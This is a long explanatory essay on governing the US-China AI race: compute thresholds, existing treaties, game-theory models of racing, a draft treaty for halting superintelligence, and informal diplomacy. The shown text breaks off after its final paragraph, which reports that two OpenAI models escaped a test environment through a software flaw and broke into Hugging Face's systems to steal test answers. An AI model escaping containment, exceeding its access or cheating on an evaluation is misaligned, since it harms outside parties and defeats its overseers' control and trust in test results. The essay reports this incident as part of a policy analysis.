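# Can an international AI race be governed without binding agreements? The nuclear comparison and the problem of verification

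## What the race is about, and what counts as a binding agreement

The AI race is the competition among companies and governments, above all those of the United States and China, to build the most capable artificial intelligence. It centres on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building them. A general-purpose model is a single system that can hold a conversation, write software, analyse documents and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some leading developers also aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. No treaty limits how far or how fast this work may go. Whether one could depends partly on how companies build these systems and partly on what "binding agreement" means, since people use the phrase for several different things.

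### What building frontier AI takes

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text, images and code through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward it for solving problems and following instructions. Training requires specialised chips, electricity, data, and researchers who can find better methods.

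Compute means computing power. Engineers measure a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and a chip or data centre by the number it can perform each second (FLOP/s). The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to the law blog Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

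Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the performance of a single H100, a data-centre chip made by the US company Nvidia. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second at the precision common in training, but developers typically get perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 H100s would need more than nine months to complete 10^26 operations, and 100,000 would need about a month. Ten thousand H100s draw roughly 10 megawatts, and 100,000 draw about 100 megawatts, the demand of a small city.

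Chips and power on that scale are physical and countable, which is why many proposals for governing AI rely on a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a training run or data centre is subject to limits or monitoring. But compute is an imperfect measure of capability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, a model that the US company xAI introduced in February 2025, took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations to train. It estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released nine months later, took about 4.2 × 10^24, roughly one eightieth as much. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many tests, while Grok 3 scored 139, so a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered only the weaker model.

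Few organisations can afford the largest AI training runs. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites industry estimates that the biggest cloud companies would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing capacity. The United States and China together outspend the rest of the world on AI, so an agreement between the two alone would cover most frontier development.

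### Who is ahead

US companies lead the AI race. According to Epoch AI's index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

The picture became less clear in July 2026, when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that it beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding tests run by the evaluator Arena. A week later, a joint British and American government study of cyberattack skill gave Kimi K3 a score of 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The two findings are compatible, because a model can match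 its rivals at building web pages, a skill with a large commercial market, and still fall well short at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Estimates from the autumn of 2026 still disagree. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state newspaper, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote in late November of a lag of up to nine months. The estimates differ partly because one measures performance and the other measures time, and a small difference in score can represent a long time. In December 2025 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 145 on Epoch AI's index, only 6 percent below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but OpenAI had released a model with that score in April, more than seven months earlier. It is still fair to say that Chinese models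 are some months behind, but the number of months depends on the skill in question, and public comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test.

### A contest between companies and between states

Companies compete for customers, investment and scarce researchers. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the frontier in the United States is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of developers, which compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. Some are unexpected, such as Meituan, a food-delivery company that released a model in June 2026 trained entirely on Chinese chips.

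For governments, national power is at stake. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes a contest that will shape the global balance of power for decades. Chatham House describes the prize in terms of a belief that whoever first builds superintelligence, or AI that equals humans across the board, would gain a strategic advantage no rival could match. Even if that belief turns out to be wrong, it affects policy, because political leaders who hold it equate slowing down with losing.

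Competition between companies and competition between states reinforce each other. A company that pauses alone risks losing its market to a domestic competitor, and a government that restrains all its companies risks falling behind a foreign one. The two levels also complicate any remedy. A treaty binds states, which must then regulate their own developers through national law. Those rules would have to cover a handful of frontier firms in the United States and, by Gul's description, dozens in China. An agreement among companies would still leave governments free to fund their own projects.

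### Four properties of an agreement

International lawyers use "binding" more narrowly than it is used in ordinary speech, where it describes an agreement that the parties will actually keep. In much of the argument over AI treaties, people confuse four properties that can occur separately. Some invented rules make the differences easier to see.

Whether an agreement is binding in the narrow legal sense depends on the kind of promise the states have made. Suppose the United States and China both accept this rule: "No company may begin a training run above 10^27 operations without 30 days' notice to the other government." If the rule appears in a treaty that both have ratified, a state that lets a company skip the notice violates international law. If it appears in a joint statement that the two presidents issue after a summit and do not intend as law, it is a political commitment. A government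 that breaks it may lose trust and damage its reputation, but it has not acted unlawfully.

A rule can be legally binding without being as precise as the notice rule. A treaty could say, "Each party shall take appropriate measures to ensure that frontier AI develops responsibly." That sentence would be fully binding in law, but very hard to break, since almost any government could describe what it already does as appropriate. Negotiators often accept such vague wording because it allows states that disagree to sign the same text.

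Verification is how one party gains confidence that another is keeping to the rules. An agreement might, for example, require each party to declare every data centre with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents and admit inspectors to any of them within 48 hours. Without inspectors, each side would have to rely on national technical means, meaning satellites, intercepted signals and other monitoring that a state can do without the other's permission. Verification therefore comes in degrees, and a rule that is easy to check for large data centres may be nearly impossible to check for small ones.

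Lastly, an agreement may set a penalty for a breach, such as "If inspectors find an undeclared data centre, the other parties shall stop selling AI chips to that state for two years." Many treaties contain no such clause, so an injured state can only protest, retaliate or withdraw. Penalties can also exist without a treaty, since a government could threaten to cut off chip exports to a country that broke a purely political promise.

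These properties can be combined in almost any way. Two states could make a political commitment that is precise and open to inspection, or sign a treaty that is vague, unchecked and without penalties. It therefore helps to ask which property a government is refusing. Chatham House concludes that enforceable AI agreements are politically untenable for both China and the United States at present, but it gives a different reason for each. China cannot accept verification that opens confidential model weights and training processes to third parties, so a less intrusive method might meet its objection. The United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by international agreement when it can regulate at home if it chooses. Because it objects to the constraint itself, better inspection technology would not change its position.

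### What states have agreed so far

One treaty covers AI in general, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. Parties must ensure that activities across the life of an AI system are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the treaty also has provisions on legal remedies, risk management and oversight. The duty is looser for private companies. A state may apply the convention's principles to them directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do.

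The convention is not yet in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified it, and a signature without ratification does not oblige a state to carry out a treaty's terms. The convention takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, at least three of them Council of Europe members, so it cannot take effect before February 2027. It will then bind its parties on how AI affects people, but it will not limit how capable AI may become.

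The United Nations has created two bodies that oblige governments to do very little. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and makes no rules. Its preliminary report of July 2026 said that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This difficulty affects every proposal for governing AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva the same month, is a political forum where governments consult one another along with companies, academics and civil society. Its second meeting is due in New York in May 2027. Its chairs must lead talks among governments towards "common understandings on priority areas", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*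 (2026). The first chairs reported that states still differ over the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance, which suggests that governments are some way from negotiating actual limits.

A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, and India hosted the most recent in February 2026. Their declarations are political commitments, mostly to general principles and further cooperation, and create no legal duties. They have had some practical results. The countries at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and 29 countries later nominated advisers to it.

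None of these arrangements caps frontier development. As of December 2026 they set no limit on the size of a training run, the number of chips in a data centre or the capability of a model. Nor does the dialogue on AI risks, with a channel for reporting incidents, that the United States and China agreed to set up in September, as described by Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. (The phrase in that title is the US administration's new name for AI in general, and has no connection with the stricter meaning of superintelligence.)

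### The nuclear comparison and the four views

People who want limits on AI and people who doubt that limits would work both often cite nuclear weapons as a precedent. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, most states have renounced nuclear weapons, while five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Under mutual assured destruction, each of two nuclear powers could destroy the other even after a surprise attack, so neither can gain by striking first.

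There are four broad views on what to do about the AI race. The first is that only a binding, verified treaty can stop it, because no state or company will hold back on trust. Supporters of informal, voluntary restraint reply that treaties take too long, and that states can reduce the danger through political commitments, technical contacts and unilateral steps. A third group expects rivals to cheat on agreements or refuse them, and wants the United States and its allies to keep their lead or deter others from seizing one. A fourth group thinks that talk of a "race" and of "nuclear" dangers misdescribes AI and makes conflict more likely.

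Much of the disagreement is about facts and history. The camps disagree about whether chips and models are enough like uranium and warheads for the same controls to work, and about what nuclear diplomacy achieved and why. They also disagree about whether making a promise legally binding changes how states behave, and whether a government could build frontier AI in secret or do forbidden work inside a known data centre.

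## The case that only a binding, verified treaty can stop a race

Supporters of a treaty argue that any smaller step would achieve little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, some other developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. On this view, a halt has to cover everyone capable of building superintelligence. Because the parties do not trust one another, each must also be able to check that the rest have stopped.

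### The security dilemma

International-relations scholars call it a security dilemma when the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind and all end up worse off. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. If the United States builds a larger data centre because it fears falling behind, Chinese officials see a rival with more computing power and cannot tell what it is for. The dilemma is worst when defensive and offensive preparations look alike, as they often do in AI. The owner of a model that finds software flaws can use it to repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and an outside observer sees the same chips in either case.

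Racing also undermines the work that might make AI safe. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), rivals who place enormous value on being first will leave less time for alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. They will also divert money from safety research and keep more of their work secret, which makes cooperation on safety harder. Officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than lag behind.

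*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare one developer's restraint with a rule for all developers. In the model, three companies go through the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule limiting how much of their compute goes to capability research, they take 69 months and the risk falls to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly and much of the benefit is lost.

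The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions that Gan borrows from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The large benefit of delay depends on another assumption, that a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. Gan's rule binds companies, so a national government could impose it on its own industry. The case for a treaty arises because the leading companies are in two countries, and neither government can regulate companies in the other.

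### Racing to the Precipice

An older and simpler model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), isolates the temptation to cut corners. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each team chooses its safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so taking more care slows it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

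A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

The calculation is simplest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But the cut also adds a disaster risk of ε in the one in *n* cases where the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). This risk rises with the number of teams and their enmity, and falls as skill matters more relative to risk-taking. When μ is at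 least *en*, every team takes full precautions.

The model has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

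The danger rises in every row of the table as teams are added, and also as teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to move faster, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will give up safety to stay ahead. But if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to take risks. Reducing enmity between teams lowers the danger in all cases. Halving it cuts the risk for five fully informed teams from 67 percent to 45 percent.

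The teams in this model choose their safety level once and have no agreement to protect, so the finding about knowledge doesn't necessarily count against a treaty, even though verification gives rivals information about each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time, and finds that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. The longer a firm can hide its progress, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to break away from a shared slow pace. Information about rivals is therefore useful once there is some restraint to monitor, though it is dangerous in a race that nobody can stop. A well-designed inspection would also confirm that a state is keeping within a limit without revealing how close it is to a breakthrough.

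### What an agreement has to change

A game with invented payoffs helps show what a treaty would need to do. Two states can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each receives 6. The winner of the race receives 10 and the loser receives −8. A disaster gives both states −100, whoever caused it.

Suppose a state racing alone causes a disaster with probability *p*. Its expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, which exceeds 6 when *p* is below about 3.6 percent. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, and the risk of disaster is higher because both cut corners. The table gives a state's expected payoff at two levels of danger.

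| | Low risk (2% if one races, 3% if both do) | High risk (10% if one races, 15% if both do) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| It races, its rival holds back | 7.8 | −1 |
| It holds back, its rival races | −9.8 | −17.2 |
| Both race | −2.0 | −14.2 |

When risk is low, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and receive −2.0, although each would receive 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a state that knew its rival would hold back could still gain 1.8 by racing. An agreement has to penalize racing enough to remove that gain. If inspectors catch every cheat, a penalty slightly above 1.8 is enough, but if they catch only half, it must exceed 3.6.

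When the risk is high, a state has no reason to cheat on an agreement that is working, since racing alone would yield −1 instead of 6. But a state that expects its rival to race should race too, because −14.2 is still better than −17.2. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects of the other. An agreement therefore mainly has to assure each state that its rival is holding back. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than about a 30 percent chance that its rival is doing the same. It needs much better evidence when the risk is closer to the 3.6 percent line. If the risk is 4 percent when one state races and 6 percent when both do, it must be 94 percent sure that its rival is holding back.

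More elaborate models show the same pattern. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. At moderate danger, both racing and restraint can be equilibria, and at high danger only restraint can. The thresholds depend on how bad a disaster would be. In the game studied in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), mutual safety becomes stable only once the maximum risk reaches about 51 percent, because a player who suffers a disaster loses only its winnings.

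Governments act on their own estimates of the risk, and those estimates may differ. If Washington puts the danger at 2 percent and Beijing puts it at 10 percent, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best response is to race too. A treaty that only assured each side that the other was complying would then fail, however good its inspectors were.

The argument for making penalties and inspections legally binding is practical and doesn't follow from this arithmetic. A treaty obliges governments to bind their own companies, as the United States did with a 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention. Whether treaties restrain the governments themselves better than informal promises do has to be judged from the historical record.

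### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could well cause human extinction, and that even a 10 percent chance of this would be unacceptable. Their treaty would be precise and legally binding, with inspections and penalties. It would stay in force until researchers solve the alignment problem, which could take decades.

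The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. The two would be the first members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. Under the Council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring and keep the technical definitions current. Its director could change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

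The draft bans any training run above 10^24 operations. It also bans training an existing model further with more than 10^23 operations, because many powerful models are already on the internet and nobody can recall them. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to open its code and data to the Technical Body beforehand and use only methods on an approved list. It would then need written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval, and the Technical Body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

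Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be housed in a declared facility. States would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and inspectors would then monitor how the chips were used. The companies would keep ownership. The threshold of 16 is based on the limits on training. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s need about a week to complete 10^22 operations and two years to complete 10^24, so someone with a small unregistered cluster could do modest work undetected, but a forbidden training run would be very slow.

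The restrictions on research are harder to accept, as the draft's commentary concedes. The draft includes them because algorithms keep improving. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations now would take 10^22 in little more than four years, and models trained within fixed compute limits would grow steadily more capable. The draft restricts work on better general training methods, on training spread across scattered sites, and on faster AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work, and states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to track. They admit that a project with a handful of researchers and ordinary hardware would be much harder to detect.

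A state that suspected another of a violation could demand an explanation within five days and then request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. Inspectors would have to get access within 24 hours of the Council's agreement. Sanctions or the surrender of hardware could follow. As a last resort, the draft permits "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The parties agree in advance not to treat these as aggression.

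States that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members, and they too could face Protective Actions if they tried to build superintelligence. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters.

These rules are weakest between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Because the Council acts by consensus, either country could veto an inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Each would still have its own intelligence services and full access to the Technical Body's data, which could give it considerable assurance that the other was complying. But the only penalties left would be those that one government could impose on the other by itself, up to an attack on a nuclear-armed state. The draft is therefore better suited to the high-risk game,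 in which both sides want to comply, than to the low-risk game, in which each side complies only under a credible threat.

### Where to set the limit

Supporters of a treaty disagree widely about how much training it should allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found compute thresholds in four: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The last of these describes a "pause button" for large training runs. It mentions 10^25 operations as a figure that regulatory proposals often use, and would have an expert panel revise the limit as algorithms improve.

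| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring from | Clusters banned above | Clusters licensed or monitored from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | no fixed cap | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 10,000 H100s | about 100 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 100,000 H100s | about 1,000 H100s |

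A ban at 10^27 would stop developers from going much further than the largest runs of 2025, while a ban at 10^24, a threshold 1,000 times lower, would forbid them to repeat what they have already done. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models above the lower threshold in mid-2025. Even Kimi K2 Thinking, which was trained with relatively little compute, used four times that limit.

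The cluster limits also matter. At the usual efficiency of 40 percent, 100,000 H100s would take about nine and a half months to perform 10^27 operations, and 10,000 would take almost eight years. The limit in *A Narrow Path* would make a forbidden run impractical on any permitted cluster, while Aguirre's would rely more on inspectors to detect one.

A low threshold for training compute leaves a margin for better algorithms, but it is harder to police because prohibited training can be done in smaller facilities. A high threshold is easier to negotiate and enforce, but as algorithms become more efficient, developers could pass the danger point without breaking the rule, and nobody knows where that point is. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do than how much compute is used to train them, but no one can yet predict a model's abilities before training it.

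### The benefits a halt would give up

A halt would have major drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues list several: useful AI that nobody would build, losses to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. To limit the damage, the draft would allow existing models to keep running and research on specialised systems for medicine or materials science to continue. But a general model that did all of this work better would be illegal, perhaps for decades.

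Whether that is a good bargain depends on the size of the danger. In the game above, mutual restraint is worth 6. If a long halt gave up so many benefits that restraint was worth only 3, a lone racer would gain at any risk below 6.4 percent instead of 3.6 percent. People who expect large benefits from AI and see little risk therefore have consistent reasons to reject the draft, and a better inspection system would not change their minds.

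A shorter pause would require less sacrifice. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, but they doubt it would be enough, since nobody knows how hard alignment is. They also reject a brief pause in which AI systems do the alignment research. They argue that early systems might be unable to solve the problem and that more capable ones might already be misaligned. This argument supports a treaty that governments can extend, but it does not establish that the first version must last for decades. States might more readily sign a fixed term with an option to renew.

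### Power in the enforcing body

The draft would give governments new powers over data centres, software and researchers, and an authoritarian state could turn these against its critics. It would also concentrate power in the states on the Council, which could amend the agreement without the consent of the other members, who could only recommend changes. The Council would judge whether a Protective Action was justified, even when one of its own members had taken it. The United States could therefore bomb a data centre in a third country and veto a finding that the strike was unlawful.

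Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of some nuclear research, and they suggest narrow legal powers and greater transparency as safeguards.

The comparison is persuasive to anyone who thinks superintelligence is close. But it compares the treaty with only the most extreme outcome, and a citizen under surveillance, or a small state with no seat on the Council, would bear the risk of abuse even if superintelligence were decades away. A larger Council would give such states more protection, but it would also add vetoes and make it harder to act within the hours or days the draft allows.

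### Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues say that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. The American position has since become more explicit. In September 2026, just after a summit with President Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Al Jazeera report *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He compared fears about AI to hoaxes and opposed cooperation with China because, he said, "we're leading by a lot".

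A leader who believes the risk is negligible will race, but one who is merely confident of winning should be more careful. In the game, if the risk of disaster is 3 percent when both race, a state would have to believe its chance of winning was above 96 percent to prefer racing to mutual restraint. So a lead is a strong argument against a treaty only for someone who also thinks the danger is very small or victory almost certain.

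China has a more specific objection, to verification that exposes model weights. The draft would require such verification for mid-sized training runs, because the Technical Body could demand copies of a model during and after training. Security rules for inspectors might soften the objection but would not remove it.

The two governments have agreed on some narrower matters, but these do not limit frontier development. Their new dialogue on AI was due to meet by November, as Berkowitz reported. At a later meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

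Supporters of the draft answer that political will can change quickly, and that governments will need a text when it does. They suggest starting with a joint declaration and information exchanges, then adding limits later. Some opinion outside government has already shifted. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 several heads of American AI companies publicly supported slower development. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a slowdown.

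Waiting, however, could make a treaty harder to verify. The draft controls the training of new models far more tightly than the running of old ones, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable of doing much to advance superintelligence by themselves. Models have improved a great deal since then. Once they can do a large part of AI research, a treaty would also have to govern what existing models are used for, which is much harder for inspectors to check than training.

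## The case for restraint through informal and voluntary steps

Supporters of informal restraint share many of the worries behind the treaty proposals, but they expect a treaty to arrive too late, if it arrives at all. They would begin with steps that need no ratification. Governments can warn each other when an AI system causes a serious incident, and can compare how they test models. Companies can slow their own work and publish the rules they follow. Each side can also practice parallel restraint, holding back on the understanding that the other will do the same.

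### Why a treaty looks out of reach

Chatham House describes barriers to an enforceable treaty that would remain even if China agreed to expose model weights and the United States became willing to constrain its industry. The United Nations works by consensus, so its texts tend to include only what the most reluctant member will accept. Regulators have too little money and expertise to check what companies tell them. When Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023, it promised £100 million over two years, which is less than the major private labs spend in a week. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and they can hardly negotiate limits without some common estimate of the risk. Chatham House therefore expects lasting rules to come only after a crisis, once inaction is plainly worse than coordination.

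This is a reason to doubt that a treaty is near, but it does not show that informal steps will work. Chatham House is pessimistic about those too, and says global talks on AI are at a standstill. That looks too bleak for a year when President Trump and President Xi discussed AI at three summits. Informal steps also need less agreement to start. A company can delay a training run without anyone else's consent, and two governments can set up an emergency line even if they disagree about almost everything they might use it for.

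### How restraint can last without a treaty

The threat of retaliation can replace treaty sanctions when states face the same choice repeatedly. In the low-risk game of the previous section, the two states chose only once, and a state gained 1.8 by racing while its rival held back. Suppose instead that they choose again with every new generation of models, and each holds back only as long as the other does. A state that races first still gains 1.8 in that round, but its rival then races too, and in every later round the first state receives −2.0 instead of the 6 it would get from mutual restraint. With these payoffs, restraint is the better policy whenever the chance of another round is above about 18 percent.

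A victim can retaliate only once it notices the cheating. If a cheat can hide for two rounds, it gains twice before losing anything, and restraint is the better choice only if the chance of each further round is above 43 percent. If it can hide for four rounds, that chance must be above 65 percent. Informal restraint therefore needs good information about rivals, just as a treaty does.

Parallel restraint also depends on each side expecting to deal with the other again. A government that expects the first superintelligence to give its owner a permanent advantage will not fear retaliation for racing, because the loser could not retaliate. On that assumption, restraint is most stable when each new model is a modest step and least stable just before superintelligence. The high-risk game is more favourable because neither side wants to race if the other is holding back, so an informal step can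 help simply by making restraint visible.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI again in September, just before Xi's state visit to Washington (Xinhua, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Berkowitz reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, focused on creating a channel for AI emergencies in those meetings.

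The September summit produced a few sentences, which each government published separately. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. They set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one. Both governments also agreed to create a channel for incidents. The wording is otherwise almost identical, but the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text refers to AI. The White House had said that the two sides agreed to use the new American term, so the governments seem to have left the summit with different understandings of even the terminology.

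These sentences politically commit the two governments to meet again and open a line of communication. They do not define an incident or require either side to report one, so a government could keep quiet about a dangerous failure at one of its companies without breaking any published promise. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

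Treasury Secretary Bessent has described more ambitious plans for the dialogue. In a speech on November 10, he said he expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). His expectation does not commit China, but if the two countries do share these methods, their officials would at least start to measure danger in the same way.

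The next summit took place in Shenzhen on November 19, during a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Neither government has published a joint text on AI from the talks, and the accounts of what the two leaders agreed do not match.

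BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and its report does not specify what the guardrails would be. The official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), written by 杨 and 王 (2026) for the state news agency, does not use the phrase. In it, Xi calls for closer coordination against AI safety risks and says that AI must always remain under human control. Trump names super intelligence, farm products and energy as fields for more cooperation. The two sides agree to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole but make no specific promise about AI.

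The agreement on military decisions is also missing from the Chinese account. The source is Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first rule would apply to a single drone choosing a target, while the second might apply only to the order to send out a fleet of drones. Without a published text, outsiders cannot tell which rule the leaders accepted, and a party accused of a breach could choose the reading that suited it. Under either reading, both countries could keep building more capable models.

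Trump used the same gathering in Shenzhen to oppose global rules for AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent saw no conflict between the military understanding and the competition for AI supremacy, and said that American labs had to keep their lead. The two policies can coexist, as arms talks and arms programmes have before. But parallel restraint depends on each side believing that the other is limiting itself, and Washington's most concrete act that week was to slow China's progress.

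The dialogue's November session may not have taken place. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry on October 8 when the first meeting would be, the spokesperson, Mao Ning, referred the question to the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* ("When will the first meeting of the China-US AI dialogue take place"). On November 17, EconoTimes described the session as still to come. By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that it had happened. The Shenzhen summit may have served as a substitute, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

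### What the companies have done

Companies moved faster than governments in 2026, partly because of an accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

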